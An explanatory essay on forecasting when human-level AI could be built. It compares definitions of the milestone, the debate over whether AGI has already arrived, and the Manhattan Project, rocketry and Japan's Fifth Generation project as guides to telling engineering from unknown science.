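# How soon human-level AI could be built, and how to tell engineering from speculation

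## What is being forecast when people ask how soon machines will think like us?

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the mental work people can do. Researchers have been trying to build one since the 1950s, and their estimates of how long it will take range from a few years to several centuries. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the facts and partly because they are answering different questions.

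In 1972, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and later led Stanford's AI laboratory, made the unusually wide estimate that human-level intelligence was "between five years and five hundred years" away. The estimate appears in notes meant to justify further funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The notes can be dated to 1972 because their computer file is dated 30 December of that year, and the agency had taken the name DARPA only that March.

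McCarthy's range was wide because researchers had not yet identified all the main problems, and solving them would take at least one "major stroke of genius". After that, the rest might take only a few years, or the field might need many discoveries, one after another. The five years at the bottom of the range are roughly the time needed for engineering, and most of the additional time would be spent waiting for ideas.

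A later remark by McCarthy has the same structure. According to BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, he said in 1978 that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the money of 0.3 Manhattan Projects (the Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb). A government can provide the money, but it cannot ensure that scientists of that calibre appear by a given year. BBVA OpenMind cites no original source, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the remark fits what McCarthy wrote elsewhere. His draft encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (1978) called human-level intelligence "far off" until someone found a way to give programs a general view of the world. George Johnson's *Machinery of the Mind* (1984) reports McCarthy's view that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein", but that AI might equally take as long as genetics,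 which needed about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the double helix.

### Possible, feasible, finished, in use

"How soon?" combines four questions, and McCarthy was already separating some of them. One is whether human-level AI is possible. McCarthy's memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) argues that it is, because intelligence is a mechanism and a computer can implement any mechanism we understand. The argument does not imply a date, and McCarthy remarked that the evidence for it had hardly changed in twenty years.

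Whether known methods are enough is a separate question, and McCarthy thought they were not, because nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a good chance of producing it by a set time. The memo describes goals for which such a programme can be defined as within "development range". McCarthy judged that computer vision as good as a human's was outside this range in 1973, while vision good enough for some factory work was probably inside it. Feasibility therefore depends on the particular goal and when it is attempted.

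AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a questionnaire for published AI researchers, defined feasibility so that respondents could put a year on it. A task counts as feasible once a lab with top-level resources would need less than a year to build a system that does it, whether or not any lab would choose to. The system can arrive later than that, since someone has to want it and pay for it.

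Forecasts may also refer to different stages in a technology's spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages can be long. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

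People often confuse these questions. For example, a proof that thinking machines are possible in principle doesn't show whether one can be built this decade, and the fact that nobody in an office uses AI is only weak evidence about what AI can do.

### What would count

Even a forecast limited to arrival must define what is arriving. The AI Impacts survey uses two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Full automation of labour (FAOL) comes when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and ...". Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring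 economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording, "could be built", again refers to feasibility. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, a world with HLMI should in theory have FAOL too.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI more loosely in an earlier survey, to mean machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much lower standard than requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

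Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the name most companies and journalists use, has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues follow OpenAI's charter in defining it as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. They admit that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute avoided the term's vagueness by asking its panel about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

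Suppose a company builds a system that does all desk work, including proving new theorems, better than leading professionals, but cannot run a restaurant kitchen because it cannot lift a pan or taste a sauce. Whether that system is human-level AI depends on the definition used.

| Definition | What the machine has to do | Does failing in the kitchen rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes |
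| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Yes, cooking is an occupation |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | Not by itself |
| AGI (Sarma and colleagues) | Most economically valuable work | Depends how much physical work "most" takes in |
| AGI (Chen and colleagues) | Almost all cognitive tasks | No, they do not count motor skill |
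| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | No, but one weak desk job would |

A date for HLMI is therefore partly a forecast about robots and prices. A machine that outperformed every worker but cost ten times as much as their wages would not qualify as HLMI. A system that could only prove theorems would fail every definition in the table, no matter how well it proved them.

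### How current models are made

The systems at issue today are mostly large language models, which are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the developer's software feeds the model text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for trillions of tokens from web pages, books, computer code and, increasingly, text generated by other models.

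Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard design, a rule of thumb for training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Developers care about training compute because models have improved fairly regularly as it has grown, and because they can buy more of it.

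The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and a person or a program scores the attempts, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether software passes its tests. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method requires a way to recognise good solutions but no examples of them, so it works best where a computer can check the result.

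An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. An agent can work like this for hours, and a company can run thousands at once. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent has to save what it learns in notes to keep it.

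### Whether it has already happened

Chen and colleagues, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that the event people are forecasting has already happened. They drop requirements that we do not impose on each other. No person is free of error or competent at everything, so they do not require a machine to be. They also do not require it to work the way a brain does or to surpass us.

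The remaining evidence comes from behaviour, which Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, divides into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the level of Alan Turing's proposed test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in writing. The middle, expert tier includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any humans make. Chen and colleagues say that current models have reached the lower two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

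They also respond to the objections that models have no body and no goals of their own. To the first, they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. To the second, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone asked it a question. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the essay first defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for bodily skill as a bias towards humans. His criticism seems fair, because the Hawking example shows that a mind can do without motor skill, but not that motor control falls outside "almost all cognitive tasks".

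The main reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a letter to *Nature*. They hold that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on tests. Because developers can train systems for tests, those that score well may still fail when conditions change slightly, as happened in medical studies they cite. They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when evidence was limited, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident answers.

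Part of the reply is out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote in the first half of 2026, when AI's best-known proofs concerned questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and they observed that some of those questions had stayed open because few people had tried them. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems and had not stayed open for lack of attention. The solution does not affect the complaint about reliability, because a system can prove a great theorem and still misjudge a news source.

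Other critics would not accept any performance as proof of intelligence. Tim Maudlin, in the comments at Daily Nous, points out that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers with no intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we know language models work by statistical prediction of tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. That argument seems too quick, because next-token prediction describes only the first stage of training, and knowing the rule that adjusted the parameters does not mean we know what the finished network does with a hard problem. But if Maudlin and Vannacci are right, a machine could do every job on Earth without being intelligent, and anyone planning for that machine would still want to know when it will be built.

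The quarrel matters less for forecasting because Chen and colleagues use a different standard from HLMI. They compare a model with one person, and don't consider cost or whether the model works unaided. HLMI means machines can do every task unaided and at lower cost than human workers. Somebody can accept the whole *Nature* argument and still think HLMI is decades away.

### How to read a median forecast

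Most forecasts are given as a single year, the median, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will have been built. Someone whose median is 2040 thinks it as likely as not that 2040 will pass without human-level AI, though the median is easily mistaken for the year in which they expect it to arrive. The spread of the forecast matters as much as the median. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2045 is making a bold claim, while one with the same median who doesn't reach 90% until 2150 is very uncertain about the date.

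Group medians need more care. AI Impacts collects three points from each respondent. Half of the respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half give their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The researchers fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to each person's points, and average the curves:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

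The group's median forecast is the year in which the members' average probability, $\bar F$, reaches one half. If one member of a two-person group gives a 95% chance of human-level AI by 2032 and the other gives 5%, the average is 50%, so the group's median forecast is 2032, although neither member thinks the chance is close to 50%.

Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so a respondent who suspects the milestone will never come can only be recorded as expecting it very late. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to assume that the milestone comes this century, which also excludes later dates and makes the median earlier. AI Impacts asks its respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so their dates don't account for the possibility of a war that halts research.

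## What makes a goal a matter of engineering and not of unknown science?

Money and staff can speed up engineering, but nobody can schedule discoveries, which is why McCarthy's range was so wide. The atomic bomb, which the United States built between 1942 and 1945, is the usual example of a goal that a government reached quickly by paying for it. Ten years earlier, no amount of money would have produced one, and historians know in detail what changed in between.

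### How the atomic bomb became an engineering problem

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Rutherford had good grounds. Physicists could release energy by firing particles at nuclei, but so few hit that the experiments used far more energy than they produced. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more, and the process would run by itself. But Szilard didn't know of any such element, and spent years testing the wrong ones, including beryllium and indium.

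In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission, and that each split released tens of millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction between atoms. By the spring of 1939 teams in Paris and New York had found that fission also releases two or more neutrons, which made uranium the element Szilard needed for his chain reaction.

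It was still unclear whether a bomb would be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and early estimates for natural uranium ran to many tonnes. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, at the University of Birmingham, calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the smallest amount in which the reaction keeps itself going. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus. Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, more than 80 times their estimate. They were wrong mainly because they overestimated how easily neutrons split uranium-235. But an aircraft can carry 50 kilograms of metal, so they were still right to conclude that a bomb could be carried by air.

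Two years later the United States began paying for the work on a large scale. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for the US Congress, dates President Roosevelt's tentative approval to January 1942 and his final approval to that December. On 2 December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium, which showed that reactors could produce plutonium, a second possible bomb material. The first bomb test followed in July 1945, about three and a half years after the tentative approval.

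At the start, physicists knew that uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction and roughly how much energy it would release. They also had an indisputable test of success, which was whether the bomb exploded. They did not know the critical mass to within a factor of ten, and no one had separated more than a microscopic amount of uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions and is only about 1% heavier.

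Both of these unknowns were quantities that somebody could go and measure. A commenter on the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* reduces the uranium route to a single division. If a bomb needs $M$ kilograms of uranium-235 and the plants produce $r$ kilograms a month, the wait in months is

$$t = \frac{M}{r}$$

According to the commenter, who cites no sources, the tenfold uncertainty about critical mass meant that the bomb might take anywhere from one year to ten. The arithmetic is sound, since a plant that makes 5 kilograms a month would need one month for a 5-kilogram core and ten months for a 50-kilogram core. People can therefore be nearly sure that a project will work while having little idea of when.

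The Manhattan Project's managers dealt with the remaining unknowns by paying for several routes at once. They built plants for three different methods of uranium separation at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and reactors for making plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. If each of three independent routes has an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1-(1-0.5)^3$, or 87.5%. A plan that needs three breakthroughs in a row, each with an even chance, has only a $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, chance of working.

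The Manhattan Project turned out to need more than one bomb design. In 1944 scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simplest design, a gun that fires one piece of metal into another. The reaction would start too early and blow the pieces apart. Los Alamos switched to a much harder design, which squeezed a ball of plutonium with carefully shaped explosives, and tested it in July 1945. The uranium bomb could still use the gun. Physicists trusted the theory behind it so much that they never tested a complete one before the US Army Air Forces dropped it on Hiroshima.

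### What the money bought

Knowing the science did not make the Manhattan Project's cost predictable. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but Stine puts spending from 1942 to 1946 at $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars.

The other standard example is Apollo, the programme that landed Americans on the Moon. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and the landing came eight years later. Apollo cost $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. In Stine's figures, spending on each programme peaked at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Other sources give 0.8% for Apollo, but that figure probably covers the whole of NASA, because it is close to the agency's total spending in 1966.

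Stine compares the two programmes with American research on energy technology after the oil crisis of 1973. That research cost about $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than either the bomb or the Moon landing, but policymakers have generally thought it less successful. Stine attributes this to the lack of a single goal. The government wanted a wider range of energy sources, products that could compete in the market and less pollution, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The research also needed private customers to buy the results, whereas the government was the customer for bombs and Moon rockets. The comparison can't isolate the effect of a clear goal, because energy research also never received more than 0.1% of GDP in a year. Still, it is a reason not to judge a programme by its total budget.

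Whether a goal is a matter of engineering depends on when it is attempted. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that the United States could have put 40% of its GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. James Chadwick had only just discovered the neutron, and nobody knew about fission, so even an official with unlimited money would have had no reason to order a plant to separate uranium-235.

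More money might have led to the discovery of fission sooner. Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it without noticing. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken apart, but few physicists took the idea seriously. If more laboratories had repeated the experiment, one of them might have recognised fission before 1938. But a government funding those laboratories in 1932 could only have improved the chances of a discovery that it could not have described in advance.

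The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a goal is a matter of engineering when people have good evidence that some method will work, can recognise success, and can list what they still don't know as quantities to measure or obstacles with several possible ways around them. A goal still depends on unknown science when a necessary step has no known method, because then nobody can say what to spend money on.

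### Surface area and the six signs

Levin and Maas, who work on politics and law, asked how to tell when human-level AI had reached the stage the atomic bomb had reached by 1942. They define a problem's surface area as how far it divides into known parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area may need a few exceptional people to make a series of theoretical advances, each building on the last, and hiring thousands of other researchers does little to speed it up. Extra funding speeds up progress more easily as the surface area grows.

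The "runway" is the period when a huge effort, called a sprint project, could build human-level AI within a few years. A sprint project would have roughly 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. It would cut work that might otherwise take more than a decade to between three and a half years, as with the Manhattan Project, and eight years, as with Apollo. At 0.4% of American GDP, it would have cost about $80 billion a year in 2020, while the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build.

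Levin and Maas propose six signs that a problem is ready for a sprint project. The bomb programme of 1942 had most of them.

| Sign | What to look for | The bomb in 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | A list of parts that would together achieve the goal | Separate uranium-235, make plutonium, bring a critical mass together quickly |
| Measured relation of inputs to results | Estimates of how much more money, equipment or data would achieve | Uranium-235 per month from a plant of a given size, still uncertain |
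| Capital intensity | Progress that depends mostly on things money can buy | Oak Ridge and Hanford took most of the money |
| Parallel routes | Several ways round each likely obstacle | Several separation methods and two bomb materials |
| Fast feedback | Tests that quickly show whether an idea works | Quick in the laboratory, slow for plants that took a year or more to build |
| Behaviour of key actors | Sudden changes in spending or secrecy by people with inside knowledge | American physicists had stopped publishing on fission |

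Unlike the others, the sixth sign concerns what insiders appear to believe, and they may be wrong, but it can still be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. For AI, Levin and Maas suggest watching whether a laboratory suddenly seeks far more money, which would imply that it has found a way to use the money. If leading scientists admit that they wouldn't know how to spend a much larger budget, that suggests the surface area is still small.

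Levin and Maas don't say how many of the signs a problem needs to count as engineering or how to weigh one against another, and they admit that the criteria are vague. A field could have plenty of capital, fast feedback and a good measured relation between inputs and results and still lack one essential idea. The first sign therefore seems the most important. It requires a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to human-level AI, and nobody can be sure that such a list is complete without knowing a good deal about the answer.

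### Where Levin and Maas placed AI in 2020

They considered three scenarios. In the first, there will be a runway, but the field has not reached it because basic discoveries are still missing. In the second, the necessary ideas already exist, and a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, falls short of human-level performance mainly because it is too small. Enlarging such a model would still raise theoretical problems, but a large number of well-paid computer scientists could confidently expect to solve them. In the third, there is no runway. Progress continues at about its usual speed until a single discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, turns existing machines into human-level AI almost at once, so there is never a point at which a sprint project would help.

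Levin and Maas thought the first scenario the most likely. Their evidence came mostly from the sixth sign. Almost none of the leading laboratories or researchers said they had a full engineering plan, and even OpenAI, which was known for making models larger, avoided strong public claims that this approach would lead to human-level AI. No AI laboratory had secured funding of several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion and could have paid for it. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million in computing. There were no credible rumours of a secret government project.

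This was reasonable evidence of what insiders believed but weaker evidence about AI itself, because investors who are all waiting for a convincing result will hold back even if the method would work. The evidence has also gone out of date, since companies now spend sums on AI that Levin and Maas thought only a few wealthy states could afford. By their own reasoning, spending on that scale suggests that the surface area has grown. However, they also warned that a government can wrongly believe it is on the runway, and gave the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme that started in 1983.

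Levin and Maas's case against the third scenario is less convincing. They point out that the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics instruments all reached their goals through large-scale engineering, and they see no reason to expect AI to be different. But all five are famous large projects, so they were bound to be examples of large-scale engineering. A list of important inventions that came from one person's unexpected idea would support the opposite conclusion. Levin and Maas do accept that nobody could rule out the third scenario in advance.

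### Working out what known science allows

Another way to judge a goal starts from the laws of nature. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, coined the term "exploratory engineering" for working out from known science what people could build with tools they don't yet have. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, says a design qualifies only if it rests on mature, well-tested theory and includes generous safety margins. This rules out wormholes, because the physics is too new, and accurate long-range weather forecasts, because they would need scientific progress as well as better equipment.

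Rockets are the best-known success. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of how fast a rocket can go. A rocket gains speed by throwing burnt propellant out behind it. If the exhaust leaves at speed $v_e$, and the rocket's mass falls from $m_0$ to $m_1$ as it burns its propellant, the speed it gains is

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second. A rocket loses roughly another 1.6 to gravity and air resistance on the way up, so it needs about 9.4 in total. A good modern engine burning hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second (Tsiolkovsky used a more optimistic figure of about 5.7). The rocket must start out $e^{9.4/4.4}$, or about 8.5, times as heavy as it is when the propellant runs out, which means that 88% of its launch mass is propellant. Gunpowder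 has an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second at best, which raises the ratio to $e^{9.4}$, or about 12,000. A rocket could therefore reach orbit on liquid propellants but not on gunpowder. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) also explains this in its account of Tsiolkovsky's work.

The equation leaves out the weight of the tanks and engines, which nobody had built in 1903. A 100-tonne single-stage rocket burns 88 tonnes of propellant to reach orbit, which leaves 12 tonnes for everything else. If the tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, they take up 9 tonnes and leave 3 for the payload. If they weigh 15% as much, they come to 13 tonnes, and the rocket can't reach orbit even with no payload.

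If the same rocket has two stages that each provide half the speed, and it drops the first stage when empty, the payload is 7.7 tonnes with the light tanks and 6.0 tonnes with the heavy ones. A designer who is unsure how much the tanks will weigh can therefore still be confident of reaching orbit with two stages. Drexler makes the same point about early rocket engineers in a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). They lacked the skill to build large aerospace vehicles, but they understood the physics and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures well enough to trust the result.

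Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, published in 1945, worked in a similar way. The farther a satellite is from the Earth, the longer each orbit takes. For a satellite that circles once in the time $T$ that the Earth takes to turn, Newton's laws give an orbital radius of

$$r = \left(\frac{GMT^2}{4\pi^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 42{,}200 \text{ km}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the mass of the Earth. From the ground, such a satellite above the equator seems to stay still, and three of them can relay signals around nearly all of the world. Clarke was about 19 years early. He also expected the satellites to be space stations with crews, which was wrong but did not affect the physics.

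### Why a sound design doesn't give a date

Exploratory engineering can show that something is possible, but not how long it will take. The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper, and the first satellite reached orbit 13 years after that. A reader in 1903 could not have predicted either date from the paper's equation. Szabo states that the purpose of exploratory engineering is to find out what can happen, and that predicting what will happen is a separate task.

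The date also depends on whether anyone will pay for the intermediate steps. Szabo mentions the idea of a "product desert" between present technology and advanced nanotechnology, where there is little to sell. AI companies have an advantage because they can sell each model while they work on the next.

Drexler's own field shows how easily a claim that a technology is possible turns into a prediction of when it will arrive. His designs for molecular machines, which would build objects atom by atom, are the most detailed example of exploratory engineering. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), he predicted in 1986 that such machines would exist within 30 years. They did not exist in 2016. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts most of the physics but says that it "says little about how fast we will acquire these capacities". Hanson thinks Drexler's conclusions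 are as compatible with several centuries of steady progress as with a sudden breakthrough, and that Drexler gives no real argument for expecting the breakthrough.

Other critics doubt that the designs met Szabo's standard. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones objects that many components are "black boxes" which nobody has worked out. At that scale surfaces stick together strongly and heat keeps everything jiggling, so it is uncertain how Drexler's tiny gears and bearings would behave. If Jones is right, some of what looked like engineering still depended on unknown science, and the boundary can be hard to see even for people who are looking for it.

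The track record is also biased toward successes. Rockets and satellites are famous because they worked, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose its examples to make a point and that including failures might make the record look much worse. Without a list of failed proposals from 1903 or 1945, nobody can say how often a design that looks sound on paper can be built.

Exploratory engineering is harder still in AI, because there is no mature theory of intelligence to start from. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) tried to apply the method to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every possible action in every universe a computer could simulate. They say that this stretches Drexler's definition. No computer can run AIXI in full, though a cut-down version could play Pac-Man and other simple games. AIXI is useful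 for finding safety problems that such agents might have, which was their aim. It doesn't help estimate when human-level AI could be built, because it gives engineers no known figure, like a rocket's exhaust speed, from which to calculate how big a practical machine has to be.

### Building a mind without understanding one

People may not need a theory of intelligence to build human-level AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that they might build a system that can reproduce human behaviour without first discovering any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI. Researchers would use learning methods of the kind they already had, with much more computing power and a lot of adjustment, and would learn many practical details along the way.

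Christiano's main evidence was the previous thirty years of AI research, in which learning algorithms with plenty of computing power and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required their designers to understand how to think. He also pointed out that researchers could already write down a program and say that it might work if they ran it on a large enough computer and tuned it for long enough, which they could not do with an idea they hadn't had yet.

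Christiano put the chance that people would ever build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and said he knew of no convincing argument against it. If it was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036. He wanted to persuade researchers to work on making such systems safe, and a one-in-ten chance is enough reason to do that work, though too low to support a confident forecast. Developers have since built language models with next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, much as he described, but that doesn't settle whether the same methods will reach human level at everything.

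In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Halina and Martin (2019) first object to the comparison because physicists had done the hard scientific work before 1942, while nobody understands the principles behind intelligence in animals or machines. The AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson makes a similar objection in *Laughable Madness* to an American commission's call in November 2024 for a Manhattan-style programme to build AGI. Thórisson says that today's generative AI took 70 years to mature and that countless questions about human intelligence remain open.

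These objections hold only if builders need the answers. Engineers sold working steam engines for more than a century before 1824, when Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient a heat engine could be. They improved their engines by trying things and measuring the results. If AI developers can do the same, the open questions about human intelligence needn't hold them up. We also can't use the 70 years that have passed to predict how many are left.

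But the lack of a theory does make prediction harder. Before Carnot, engineers could see that engines were improving but couldn't know where the improvement would stop. AI developers who measure how performance rises with computing power are in much the same position. The trend may be very regular, but they can't be sure it continues beyond the largest model they have tried. They mostly have to train the next model to find out, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos could calculate that their uranium gun would work before anyone fired it.

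Halina and Martin's second objection is that researchers don't agree on how they would recognise general intelligence, whereas everyone involved in the first bomb test knew afterwards that they had succeeded. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, arguing that pursuing such a contested idea makes it harder for the field to choose good goals. This is a weakness in any plan whose only stated goal is "AGI". A government could avoid much of it by choosing one definition and a matching test, such as whether a system can do every office job as well as the people who hold those jobs now. Others would say that this wasn't general intelligence, but the engineers would know what they were trying to build. The test would be slower and messier than an explosion, because there would be thousands of jobs to check.

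The other three objections are about people, money and motivation. The bomb programme brought together an unusual number of the world's best physicists, many of them refugees from Europe, to work on one goal under military secrecy. AI researchers work for competing companies with different aims. The bomb programme also had a budget of about $30 billion in 2019 money, which was unprecedented at the time, and Halina and Martin doubted that a government would pay that much in peacetime. In 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator, when its cost reached $12 billion. Finally, those who worked on the bomb feared that Germany would build one first, and Halina and Martin did not see the same urgency in AI.

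These three differences made a crash programme less likely in 2019, but none of them shows that one would fail. A political decision or a rush of investment can change them without any scientific discovery. The objection about money is already out of date. The first two objections matter more for judging whether the remaining work is engineering.

Halina and Martin do see one likeness to the bomb project, in that they expect AI researchers to have no more control over what they build than the physicists had over the bomb. The physicists had little say in how the government used it. In 1945 a group of them in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which warned of an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon, but the government used it anyway.

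They suggest the electrical grid as a better model for AI. Private companies built it piece by piece while people argued about who should run it. This comparison describes how AI is spreading through the economy rather well, but it is less helpful for judging when human-level AI will first exist. Electricity took decades to spread, but Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station in Manhattan began supplying its first customers on 4 September 1882, when almost every home in America still used oil, gas or candles for light.

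## What happened when governments and firms paid for thinking machines before?

Since 1982, governments and companies have paid for at least four large programmes to build thinking machines or a computer model of the human brain. Japan's Fifth Generation project, the American military's Strategic Computing Initiative, the common-sense database Cyc and the European Union's Human Brain Project all missed their most ambitious goals. They are the closest we have to a test of whether funding could have produced thinking machines earlier. Two of Levin and Maas's six signs are especially useful for explaining the failures: whether the builders knew which sub-problems they had to solve, and whether anyone had measured how results improved as the inputs grew.

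### Japan's logic machines

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to overtake Western computing with machines that processed knowledge instead of numbers. In *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Watkins describes the hope that such a computer would find out what its user wanted and then do it.

The project depended on logic programming. A programmer writes down facts and rules, such as "Ann is Bob's mother" and "a parent's mother is a grandmother", and the computer answers a question by searching for a chain of rules that proves the answer. Each step is an inference. Separate processors can try different chains at the same time, so the researchers planned machines with many processors. *Aim of the Project*, from ICOT, the institute that ran the work, gives this combination of knowledge processing and parallel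 processing as the project's purpose.

Faster search helps less than one might expect. If the computer can choose among $b$ rules at each step and a proof takes $d$ steps, there are roughly $b^d$ chains to try. In the same time, a machine that is $k$ times faster can search deeper by only

$$\Delta d = \frac{\ln k}{\ln b}$$

steps. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster gets three steps further. Programmers can add rules that steer the search towards promising chains, but then the result depends on those rules, and nobody knew how to write them for problems in general.

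*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The managers were fairly cautious. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, they divided the work into three stages and set each stage's plans and budget only after seeing the results of the previous one. By 1992 they had a working parallel prototype, which they called the fastest symbol-processing machine.

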